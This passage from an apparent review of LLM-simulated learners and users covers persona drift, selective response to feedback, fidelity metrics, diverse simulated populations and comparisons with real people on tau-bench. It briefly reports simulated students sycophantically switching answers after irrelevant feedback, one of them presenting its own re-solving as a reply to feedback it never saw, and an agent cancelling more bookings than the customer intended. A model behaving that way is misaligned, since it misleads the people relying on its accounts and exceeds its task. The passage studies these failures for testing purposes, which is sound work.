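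More capable models generally leaked less, but more reasoning did not consistently help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on single questions than it did without reasoning, but more in all three versions with a conversation. A model that reasons for longer may work out the correct answer before it replies, which could make the answer harder to leave out, though the study can't confirm this.

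### Drift without a trigger

A simulated learner can also lose its character gradually, even without pressure from a teacher. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models that couldn't see the student's instructions rated how strongly the student's latest messages showed 18 symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54.

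Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still gave answers that fitted their persona when asked about it directly, even as the persona faded from their spontaneous behaviour. A questionnaire halfway through a conversation could therefore miss the problem, much as a written test does.

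They compared three remedies: reminding the model to remember its persona, repeating the whole persona description, and having a separate model compare the student's recent messages with the first rating and write a short instruction about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. From the second rating onwards, reminders slowed the decline by 22–27%, repeating the description slowed it by 35–38%, and the specific instructions slowed it by 87%. No remedy stopped the decline, and even with specific instructions the score ended at 18.9, partly because much of the loss came before the first intervention. Intervening only when the score had moved too far worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule.

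The study has no data from real people for comparison. A real student with ADHD would not show every symptom equally throughout a chat, and some of the decline may reflect a change of subject. The scores also measure behaviour, not knowledge, but the third remedy would be easy to adapt to learners. After each reply, a checker could compare the pupil's work with her rule and, if she had just borrowed correctly, tell the model to return to subtracting the smaller fraction from the larger. Nobody in these studies has tried this with knowledge.

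### Giving up a misconception for the right reason

A pupil like Raphael, who is forbidden to learn, suits a teacher practising questions. To test a tutor, a developer needs a pupil who can learn, and who learns because the tutor has found the mistake. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, built a test of this. The model plays a student who has given a wrong answer, and it then receives one of three kinds of feedback. For the pupil who works out 4 1/3 − 2 2/3 as 2 1/3, they might be:

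- **Targeted feedback:** she took 1/3 from 2/3, when the problem asks her to take 2/3 from 1/3, so she needs to break up one of the wholes.
- **Misaligned feedback:** she should find a common denominator before she subtracts. This is sensible advice about fractions, but it addresses someone else's mistake.
- **Generic feedback:** the answer is wrong, and she should try again.

A pupil with a real misconception should correct her answer after the targeted feedback much more often than after the other two. Do and colleagues measure this with the Selective Flip Score (SFS). If F_T, F_M and F_G are the rates at which the simulated student switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, then

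SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

The score is 1 for a pupil who responds only to targeted feedback. It is 0 for one who always corrects herself or never does, so readers need the three rates to interpret it.

Do and colleagues tested seven open models on arithmetic problems with known error patterns and on questions from Eedi. The table shows the results for four of the models on the arithmetic problems.

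| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Asking the models to consider whether the feedback applied to their reasoning raised the best score to only 0.14. A tutor tested on the strongest of these pupils would look almost equally good whether it diagnosed the error, misdiagnosed it or just said "try again".

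In most replies, the simulated student engaged with the feedback and gave a plausible explanation of the correction, even when the feedback concerned a different mistake, so the replies did not look like blind agreement. In one case, a Qwen3 model justified its new answer by noting that absolute values can't be negative, a point made only in the targeted feedback, which it had not received. The model had solved the problem again and presented the solution as a response to the teacher.

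One objection is that the prompt gave the model only the wrong answer, not the misconception behind it, so the model could hardly judge which feedback was relevant. Do and colleagues weakened this objection with a further experiment, in which the models explained their wrong answers before receiving any feedback. Several models, particularly the stronger ones, gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception, and then abandoned it as readily as before. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the prompt stated the misconception and specified what would and wouldn't change the student's mind.

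That difference probably also explains why Do and colleagues found stronger models less selective, while Xu and colleagues found that stronger models leaked less. Raphael's profile sets out his wrong rule and how he should respond to teaching, and stronger models tend to follow detailed instructions better. But when given only a wrong answer, a stronger model is more likely to solve the problem.

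### Training a pupil to be selective

Training helped much more than prompting. Do and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote to suit each kind of feedback, such as a correction after targeted feedback and an objection or confusion after the others. The SFS of Qwen3 4B rose by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.250 on Eedi's questions, and that of Llama 3.1 8B rose by 0.447 and 0.090. Eedi's misconceptions are more finely divided, so advice about a neighbouring misconception is harder to recognise as irrelevant.

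Reinforcement learning added further gains in most cases. After targeted feedback, the model received a reward of 1 for reaching the correct answer and −1 otherwise. After the other two kinds it received −0.5 for reaching the correct answer and 0.5 otherwise. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is

⅓(2F_T − 1) + ⅓(½ − F_M) + ⅓(½ − F_G) = ⅔ · SFS

so raising the reward also raises the SFS. A simulated student trained on one set of problems also became more selective on the other.

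However, the ideal behind this training is an assumption about pupils. Some real pupils who have made a slip correct themselves when a teacher says only that the answer is wrong, and others fail to understand a perfectly targeted explanation. Do and colleagues have no data on how often either happens, so an SFS close to 1 might be as unrealistic as one close to 0. The score is useful for detecting a simulated pupil that responds to everything, but choosing a realistic target for it would require lessons with real pupils.

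A more radical option is to remove the knowledge from the model. Scarlatos and colleagues cite a 2026 attempt to make a model unlearn particular concepts and then study how it relearns them through tutoring.

### Comparing simulated turns with real ones

Scarlatos and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using records of about 2,000 online chats in which human tutors helped British middle-school pupils with Eedi's mathematics questions. At each point in a chat, they gave a model everything up to the tutor's latest message, had it write the pupil's next message, and compared the result with what the pupil had actually written.

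They used seven measures, four of which appear in the table. The first is whether the real and simulated pupils' messages make the same kind of move, such as answering, acknowledging the tutor or saying they don't understand. The second is whether both answers are right or both wrong. The third is whether the simulated pupil made the same error when the real one was wrong. The fourth is how similar the messages are in meaning, where 1 is identical. For the third row of the table, they deliberately cheated by including in the prompt a summary of the pupil's behaviour in the very conversation to be simulated.

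| Simulated pupil | Same kind of move | Both right or both wrong | Same error | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, role-play prompt | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the conversation | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with preference training | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

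The small fine-tuned models resembled pupils more closely than the prompted models did in everything except correctness, where the prompted models were slightly ahead because both they and the pupils mostly answered correctly. The most serious result for anyone testing a tutor is that when a real pupil made a mistake, the fine-tuned models made the same mistake less than 10% of the time. Even the model with the summary did so only 19% of the time.

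Style was easier to learn. When a tutor asked whether a pupil was ready to enter an answer, the real pupil wrote "yes", the fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you", and the reasoning model added thanks, punctuation and the letter of its answer. Real pupils averaged 4.1 words a turn. GPT-4.1 with an example conversation averaged 10.9, while the model with preference training was too brief, averaging 2.3. The simulated pupils sounded much alike under every method, whereas some real pupils were chatty and others seemed helpless throughout.

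The highest score a simulator could reach is unknown, because the same pupil might answer differently on another day and there is no second sample of her replies to compare with the first. The two halves of the Norwegian pupils allowed such a comparison. The test is also easier in one respect than simulating a whole lesson, because each prediction starts from a real conversation. A reply that is too clever has no effect on the next one, whereas in a fully simulated lesson the mistakes would accumulate.

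### Using a pupil's own history

The fine-tuned models in that study had no information about a pupil beyond the current chat. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Am I?*, gave a simulator information about the pupil's earlier answers and chats. Their data, from an online mathematics platform, include 1,775 tutoring chats and 66,705 answers to practice questions by 670 pupils. One model reads each pupil's eight most recent answers and three most recent chats and writes a profile of the skills she has mastered, how they have changed, her recurring errors, her conversational habits and her writing style. A second model reads the profile and writes her next message.

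Duan and colleagues trained both models on real chats. To make the second model use the profile, they generated replies from profiles of pupils with different mastery of the relevant skill, kept those that differed enough from the real reply, and trained the model to prefer the real one. They rewarded the first model when its profile made the pupil's actual messages more probable.

For one pupil who had answered one of three questions on square numbers correctly, GPT's profile reported no recurring misconception. After training, the profile described trouble applying familiar facts about squares more generally, and listed phrases she tended to use, such as "i dont understand". This profile is more useful for predicting her words, but the reward depends only on that usefulness, so a plausible but false diagnosis could earn it too.

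The profiles helped with every measure. On "same error", GPT-5.4 scored 0.094 with the pupil's history in its prompt, a fine-tuned model without history scored 0.102, and the full method scored 0.149. The full method also matched the kind of move in 64% of turns, compared with 59% without history and 50% for GPT-5.4. What a pupil knows and how she talks were connected. In a test on part of the data, removing the description of her habits also made the simulated errors slightly less accurate, and removing the description of her knowledge made the model worse at predicting her kind of move.

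Even so, the simulated pupil failed to reproduce the real pupil's error in about 85% of cases, and Duan and colleagues tested only single turns. *HACHIMI-II* updates the description during the conversation. Before each reply, the system infers from the evidence so far what the learner currently knows, and limits the knowledge, depth of reasoning and errors in the reply accordingly. In tests on three sets of answers and two sets of dialogues, this inferred state accounted for most of the improvement.

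### StudentSim's two measures

The studies so far test either whether a simulated student behaves like a particular person or whether it responds to teaching. *StudentSim*, a training method from Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois, measures both. Behavioural fidelity is how closely the simulator's response to a problem it hasn't seen matches the student's own. Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulator moves from the student's wrong response to the correct one after reading a tutor's guidance.

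The tests cover 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. In chess, fidelity is the share of positions in which the simulator chooses the player's actual move. In mathematics, it is the share of questions on which the simulator picks the student's actual answer from four options; the other three are common answers from other students. In English, it is how closely the number and kinds of errors in the simulator's essay match those in the learner's.

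Each student has few records, so training has two stages. The first fine-tunes a small model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, on records from 100 to 200 students in the subject. This teaches it common mistakes and how a tutor's message changes a student's answer. The second stage continues training on a single student's records, about 1,000 in chess, 153 in mathematics and 73 in English, which gives one simulator per student.

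| Subject | Measure | Comparison model | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fidelity | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Chess | Responsiveness | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | Fidelity | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| English writing | Responsiveness | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | Fidelity | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | Responsiveness | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

In chess, the comparison model is Maia2, which predicts human moves from the position and the player's rating. In the other subjects, the comparison model is Qwen3 without the extra training.

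StudentSim's most convincing result is its fidelity in chess. In one position, three players chose three different moves, and their simulators reproduced all three, while Maia2 predicted the same move for everyone. StudentSim's lead over GPT-5.4 overstates the benefit of training, because StudentSim's prompt includes the five moves Maia2 rates most likely and GPT-5.4's does not. Maia2 is the fairer comparison, and StudentSim's gain over it is about 6 percentage points.

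In mathematics, the students' answers were correct in 70.6% of the test records. A simulator that always chose the correct answer would therefore have a fidelity score of about 0.71, higher than StudentSim's 0.64, but it would be useless as a pupil because it would never make a mistake. The fidelity score in mathematics is thus weak evidence of whether StudentSim makes the right mistakes.

### What responsiveness rewards

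A deeper problem with guidance responsiveness is that it measures whether the simulator reaches the correct answer, not whether it reacts as the student did. The chess and mathematics data contain no student reactions to the guidance, because language models wrote it afterwards and the students never saw it. In English, real teachers corrected the essays, but the target is still the teacher's correction rather than the learner's next attempt.

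In one chess test, a player had made a serious mistake by pushing a pawn. The guidance was to compare this with a queen move that gives check, but it didn't name the square. StudentSim found the best move and GPT-5.4 chose the wrong square, so StudentSim scored the point. But nobody knows whether she would have found the move. If she wouldn't have, GPT-5.4's wrong move was the more accurate simulation.

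A pupil who understands every hint the first time would therefore get a perfect score. A strong chess program that ignored both the player and the guidance would come close, because the target is a chess program's best move. StudentSim reached the target 99.6% of the time when the chess guidance explained the correction directly, and 76% of the time when it only asked leading questions. It makes sense that direct explanations worked better, but real players might have reached the target far less often in both cases.

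Training builds in the same assumption, because every guided example, including those from an individual student's records, ends with the correct answer. The second stage can teach the simulator which mistakes a student makes, but not which explanations she fails to understand. *StudentSim* defends this choice by arguing that educational assessment often scores how far learners get with help, and that a tutor in training needs a signal of whether its guidance led to the right answer. It leaves the question of whether the simulator matches what real students do after guidance to controlled studies. The first argument holds for real learners, whose success with help is informative because they can fail. A simulator trained always to succeed gives the same positive signal for guidance that would have left the student confused, which matters because the researchers went on to use StudentSim to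 train a chess tutor.

The responsiveness figure for mathematics also needs to be measured again. On a subset of 315 records, the same trained simulator scored 0.565 on one run and 0.952 on another. The researchers attribute the difference to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and report that the score on all 879 records is stable. But rounding should push borderline answers in both directions, so it does not easily explain a net change of about 120 answers out of 315.

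Two additions would make the measure more informative. The first is the control that Do and colleagues used, which gives the simulator guidance about the wrong mistake. If the simulator corrects itself just as often as it does after relevant guidance, it isn't learning from the tutor. The second is a comparison with real lessons. The Eedi chats contain thousands of hints from human tutors, each followed by a pupil's actual reply. A developer could group the hints by kind, find how often real pupils answered correctly after each kind, and check that simulated pupils do so at about the same rates.

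## Building a varied population of simulated users

The small models that learned to write like Eedi's pupils sounded much alike, although the real pupils did not. A tutor that works with one such simulated pupil will probably work with a thousand of them, so developers will learn little from the thousand conversations about how the tutor would do in a real school. They therefore need simulated pupils that differ from one another as well as resemble real ones.

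### Why simulated populations bunch together

The obvious approach is to write many personas (descriptions of imaginary people) and have a model play each one. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,144 personas. Each combined 26 attributes, such as age, country, political views and hobbies, and stated whether the person was low, neutral or high on each of five personality traits. Eight models took a 44-question personality test as these people, and 2,058 real Americans had taken the same test.

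The researchers drew a circle around each real person's answers, reaching as far as that person's near neighbours among the real people. Coverage is the share of these circles that contain at least one simulated person. The researchers also estimated the answers' dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which similar people's answers differ. The last two columns of the table show the rank correlation between trait scores and assigned levels, and the gap between the "high" and "low" people in standard deviations.

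| Who answered | Coverage | Dimension | Match with assigned traits | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, has the highest dimension, but it barely followed the personas and its answers mostly fell outside the human range. The models that followed the personas best exaggerated them. Xiao and colleagues compare the gaps in these models' scores with the 0.1 to 0.5 that is typical between groups of people. That comparison is too harsh because those groups were not chosen for the trait. If real people's scores follow a normal distribution, the top and bottom thirds are about 4.1 within-group standard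 deviations apart. Every model with a match above 0.9 had a gap of at least 7.7, so these models do exaggerate, but less than the original comparison suggests.

Models also ignore much of what a persona contains. When the simulated people introduced themselves, 89% mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 30% mentioned their age and 23% their social class. On 17 of 131 moral questions, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 people. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage slowly and left it far below the human level, because new personas mostly led to behaviour that the model had already produced.

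Further training on literary characters, which turned Llama 3.1 8B into CoSER-Llama-8B, cut coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Training on real users might give a different result, because characters in novels are not a sample of the public. The study also leaves out the leading commercial models.

### Profiles that a model invents

Developers often have a model write the personas as well. In *Simulating User Diversity in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, Ahmad, Hillmann and Möller (2025) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, each invent 100 prospective students as users of a chatbot about degree courses at the Technical University of Berlin. They prompted the models for diverse users in realistic proportions and included a running count of the attributes already used.

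GPT-4o generated 100 users, all of them applicants for a master's degree. o1 produced 33 bachelor's applicants, 44 master's applicants, 14 exchange students and 9 who were unsure. It also produced 45 women, 45 men and 10 people of diverse gender, whereas GPT-4o produced 61 women and 31 men. o1 could evidently keep its groups balanced, but its even split between women and men did not match the university's student body, which is 65.2% male. A model has no reliable information about the proportions at a particular university.

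Differences between profiles also had little effect on how the users talked. Ahmad and colleagues had 57 of o1's users talk to the chatbot. Those with a formal style averaged 12.1 words per message, and those with an informal style averaged 12.7.

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, addressed this by scoring personas on their behaviour. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to improve a program that writes personas. Versions scored well if their personas gave widely spread answers to questionnaires. Most of the best programs first used a number sequence to place each person on every relevant scale, such as budget, and then had a model turn the positions into a description. As with the simulated SAT students, making the important choice outside the language model, in this case where each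 person falls on the scales, worked better.

On a personality test, 100 of these personas covered 62.9% of the range of answers given by 1,000 real people. Personas from a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten to increase diversity covered 54.1%, and personas consisting only of a name covered 28.1%. A dataset built to match US demographic statistics covered only 51.5%, so getting the mix of ages and occupations right did not produce a realistic mix of personalities. A separate sample of real people covered about 91%, so even the best program's coverage was almost a third lower than that sample's.

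### Profiles extracted from real conversations

Developers can also get variety by basing simulated users on real ones. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) built 7,275 profiles from WildChat. GPT-4o read each person's messages and wrote up to 15 instructions for imitating them, with quotations from the person as examples. One instruction is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, and one of its examples is "hmm i think the older people". The quotations show how strong each habit should be.

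For 600 real conversations, a simulated user received the person's goal, either alone or with the profile, and talked to GPT-4o. A GPT-4o judge then compared the new conversation with the original. The table shows how often the judge found that the two users matched.

| Aspect | Goal only | Goal and profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| How the user shares information and asks questions | 7.7% | 36.0% |
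| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

The profiles helped with everything except technical knowledge, where there was little room for improvement. The figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Zhu and colleagues removed quotations taken from the test conversation but kept the instructions. In 150 cases the whole profile came from that one conversation, so the model had a description of the behaviour it had to reproduce. The profiles also cover only the kinds of people who appear in WildChat. By the researchers' estimates, which are rough for age, 72% are under 35, and only 38 profiles belong to people aged 55 or over.

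### Instructions that get exaggerated

Writing "be impatient" in the prompt is much easier than extracting profiles, but models overdo such instructions, some more than others. Zhu and colleagues call this directive amplification. *τ-bench* describes some of its customers as upset or insistent. When the instruction called the customer "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them.

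Theatrical behaviour by simulated users affects test results. Removing the emotional instructions raised the agent's average success on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, success rose from 60.5% to 77.2%, although GPT-4o was hardly theatrical. Removing an instruction can therefore make a task easier in other ways, for example because the customer no longer insists on something.

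Adding real profiles to the simplified tasks lowered average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of real communication styles. But the effect varied by simulator, from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5. The largest loss came from a model that they say ignores persona instructions entirely, so differences of this size may have little to do with the profiles.

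The simulator also caused some failures. In one task, the customer was supposed to cancel two particular bookings, but a simulated customer with a terse profile asked the agent only to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four.

### Difficult users and rare questions

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, avoid this problem by separating what the user has to communicate from how she behaves. A tracker checks off each piece of information in the user's goal and doesn't let the conversation end until she has provided all of it. Other components then add four kinds of difficult behaviour:

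- **Unavailable requests:** the user asks for something that the agent's software cannot do, such as choosing a window seat.
- **Digressions:** she brings up unrelated topics and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience:** each failure or delay makes an angry outburst more likely, and after the first outburst she stays hostile.
- **Incomplete messages:** she writes only a few words, or sends a message like "I want to res" before finishing it. The tracker marks the missing information as unsent, so she provides it later.

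The researchers tested five agents on *τ-bench* and on a set of booking tasks. Digressions reduced success the most, by 29% on average compared with cooperative users. On the booking tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 92.7% of the time with cooperative users and between 88.2% and 90.7% of the time with users who showed one kind of difficult behaviour. Weaker agents' success rates fell much more. All the agents apologised far more often to impatient users, which used up some of the 30 steps they had for each task.

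The simulated users caused less trouble when a prompt described the same behaviours without a tracker or other components to enforce them. With users who both digressed and wrote incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 87.6% of the time against the prompted version and 76.1% against the full one. Nine people who compared the two versions found the full one more realistic in about 70% of cases, but they did not compare either with real customers. The tracker also prevents simulated users from behaving like some of the most difficult real customers, who hang up or never mention the booking number.

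Rare questions are another source of failure. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator, ProfileSim, on 72,296 real calls in which Chinese companies sold financial products. The simulator receives a profile of the person and a topic to raise. The researchers sorted the topics into 73 kinds in nine groups and counted how often customers moved from one group to another. ProfileSim picks the next group largely according to these rates, then picks a topic within it with equal probability, so rare topics come up more often than in real calls.

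On the rarest 20% of topics, a language-model judge gave the sales agent's replies an average score of 3.49 when ProfileSim played the customer, against 4.18 to 4.45 when general-purpose models did so from the same profiles. The researchers consider the lower score a success because, in their view, it exposes weaknesses in the agent. But ProfileSim's messages averaged only 11 Chinese characters, and only 52% of them followed the assigned topic. Vague messages also lead to poor replies, so without the agent's scores on real callers' rare questions, we can't tell whether the low score reflects weaknesses in the agent or the vagueness of ProfileSim's messages.

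### Users who sound human but use different words

The easiest way to check a simulated user is to ask a judge whether it sounds human. Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRRORBENCH*, did this for six simulators on 795 conversations from four public datasets, and also measured the variety of the simulators' vocabulary. One measure is the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words. They reported each result as its distance from the real users' average in the same dataset.

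Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sounded most human to the judge on every dataset. On ClariQ and QULAC, where people clarify a search request, the judge picked them as the human more often than it picked the real person. Their vocabulary still differed from that of real people. Claude used a wider range of words than people did on ClariQ, while every simulator used a narrower range on QULAC.

The QULAC result is less certain, because the real users' messages there are too short for the moving window to work. The measure then becomes the number of different words in the text divided by the total, which falls as a text gets longer. A simulator would therefore appear to have a poorer vocabulary just because it wrote longer messages. The realism verdicts also depend on which model is the judge. When GPT-4o played the user, one realism score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 across judges.

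These measures also describe one user at a time, so a separate check has to compare the whole population.

### Comparing whole populations

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, built such a check. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had each simulator pursue the same goals with an AI assistant. The comparison has three steps:

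1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation under six headings, such as how she makes requests, responds to the assistant and provides background information.
2. Another model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the real and simulated conversations into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
3. The researchers calculate the share of real and of simulated conversations in each group and compare the two sets of shares using JSD.

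Two further measures distinguish two ways a simulator can fail. One is high when the simulator rarely does things that real users often do, and the other is high when it often does things they rarely do.

Mehri and colleagues checked the groups by showing 15 people three descriptions at a time, two from the same group and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Using anywhere from 50 to 2,000 groups instead of 500 hardly changed the ranking of the simulators.

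The table shows JSD for some of the 24 simulators and for two mixtures. The values appear to be calculated with natural logarithms, which would make the maximum about 0.69 instead of 1.

| Who plays the user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |
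| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |

With 5,000 conversations in 500 groups, two samples from the same population would differ by about 0.025 through chance alone. The two sets of real users are therefore about as similar as this method can measure, and every simulator is far from them. A simple classifier could tell simulated from real behaviour at least 90.9% of the time for every simulator.

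Part of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users talked to OpenAI models and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5, and people respond differently to different replies. The comparison between two sets of real users does not include this difference. Rankings of the simulators are more reliable, since they all talked to the same assistant, but UserLM-8b has an unfair advantage because its training data overlap with the test conversations.

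On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. It failed to reproduce terse, commanding users, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely show. The simulators also resembled one another, with a JSD below 0.10 in 30% of pairwise comparisons, so switching simulators may add little variety.

As a remedy, Mehri and colleagues chose at random which of two simulators played the user in each conversation. This helped when the two behaved differently or were already the closest to real users. Mixing a Gemma model with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, did worse than the Gemma model alone. The gains were small, and the best mixture on coding was still about eight times as far from real users as other real users were.

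### Traits that occur together

A simulated population can match the real share of every attribute and still combine the attributes in the wrong proportions. Suppose that half of a tutor's real users are novices and half are impatient, and that these are mostly the same people. A developer who draws each attribute separately gets roughly equal numbers of all four combinations. The success rates in the last column are invented.

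| User | Real share | Share when drawn separately | Tutor's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, impatient | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Novice, patient | 10% | 25% | 80% |
| Experienced, impatient | 10% | 25% | 80% |
| Experienced, patient | 40% | 25% | 95% |

In both the real and simulated populations, half the users are novices and half are impatient. The tutor succeeds with 66% of the real users but 71% of the simulated ones, because the simulated population has too few of the users the tutor serves worst.

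The error depends on how the traits interact. In the table, each trait alone lowers the tutor's score by 15 points, and the two together lower it by 65. If they lowered it by only 30 together, both populations would give 80% and the wrong combinations would cause no error. The results of Shim and colleagues suggest that traits often interact. On the booking tasks, digressions alone lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 3.4 points and incomplete messages alone lowered it by 4.5, but users who did both lowered it by 16.6. For five of the six pairs they tested, the combined drop was larger than the sum of the two separate drops.

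Xiao and colleagues combined their personas' attributes at random, which suited a stress test but would be a poor basis for estimating performance. The safest way to keep combinations realistic is to sample whole profiles of real people, as RealUserSim does. Likewise, for mastery profiles, the developer needs to know how common each complete profile is, not how common each skill is.

### Real proportions or extra rare users

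To find out how well an agent will do, a developer should sample simulated users in their real proportions, preferably estimated from the agent's own conversation logs, but should include many more rare users when looking for failures. Paglieri and colleagues argue that aiming for typical users gives a false sense of security when unusual users cause the worst failures.

Suppose 2% of users write only in fragments, and the agent fails in 10% of its conversations with them. A test of 200 conversations that samples users in their real proportions has about a one in three chance of including at least one of these failures. If half of the 200 conversations are with these users, the test will almost certainly include several.

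Paglieri and colleagues tested an invented food-delivery plan on groups of simulated users. Their 25 personas raised 77% of the problems raised across all groups, while personas with only a name raised 16%. The problems included too little space in a shared fridge and older customers who need to order by landline. Because the total includes only problems that simulated users thought of, the test doesn't measure how many real customers' problems every group missed.

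A single test can serve both purposes if the developer weights the results afterwards. The estimated overall success rate is the sum of each group's success rate in the test multiplied by its real share of users. In the example, the success rate with fragment writers would count for 2% and the rate with everyone else for 98%. The overall estimate is less precise because the test includes fewer ordinary users. If the agent succeeds with about 80% of ordinary users, testing 100 of them instead of 196 raises the standard error of the overall estimate from about 2.8 percentage points to 3.9.

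Weighting can correct the proportions of the groups but not their behaviour. If the simulated users who write in fragments are easier to understand than the real ones, the estimate will be too high whatever their weight. Simulators do imitate some groups better than others, for instance speakers of certain dialects or people from certain countries.

Training an agent also requires choosing a mix of users. Shim and colleagues trained a small agent on successful booking conversations. When trained only on cooperative users, it succeeded 73.0% of the time with users who wrote incomplete messages. Training on equal amounts of the four difficult behaviours raised this to 78.4%, and adding extra incomplete messages raised it to 82.3%. The average over all kinds of users was nearly the same for the two mixes (86.9% and 86.6%), because the agent trained on extra incomplete messages did slightly worse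 with the other kinds of users. Shim and colleagues recommend equal amounts by default, with more of a particular kind of user if the agent must meet a minimum standard for that kind.

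## Testing an agent with simulated users: what carries over to people

A company that runs its tutor against simulated pupils may want to know how often lessons succeed, which of two versions is better, what goes wrong, or how pupils will rate the tutor. The same simulator can be good for answering one of these questions and bad for another. If every simulated pupil is slightly too able, all the success rates will be too high, but the better version may still score higher. To find out which results carry over, researchers have to give real people the same tasks with the same agent.

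### The same 165 tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared human and simulated users on *τ-bench*, a set of customer-service tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States, who read a task's instructions, chatted with the agent as the customer and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customer on the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

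The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, reaching 77.8% with one of them. A tester using that simulator would see about 22 failures per hundred conversations, compared with about 36 with people.

The transcripts suggest why. In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name, ZIP code and order number, the person playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later, when it asked which order he meant, "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and soon confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. It took three turns, compared with eight for the person.

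Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, one person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or people than it did with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to realism. A simulator that is both too helpful and easily confused could therefore match the human success rate by accident.

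The human figure of 63.6% also has weaknesses. The participants were paid to act out someone else's task, and a language model discarded conversations in which they seemed to act badly or answer the survey carelessly. Companies can't exclude careless customers, which suggests that the figure is too high. But real customers know their own orders better than someone who has just read about them, which suggests that it is too low.

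### The User-Sim Index

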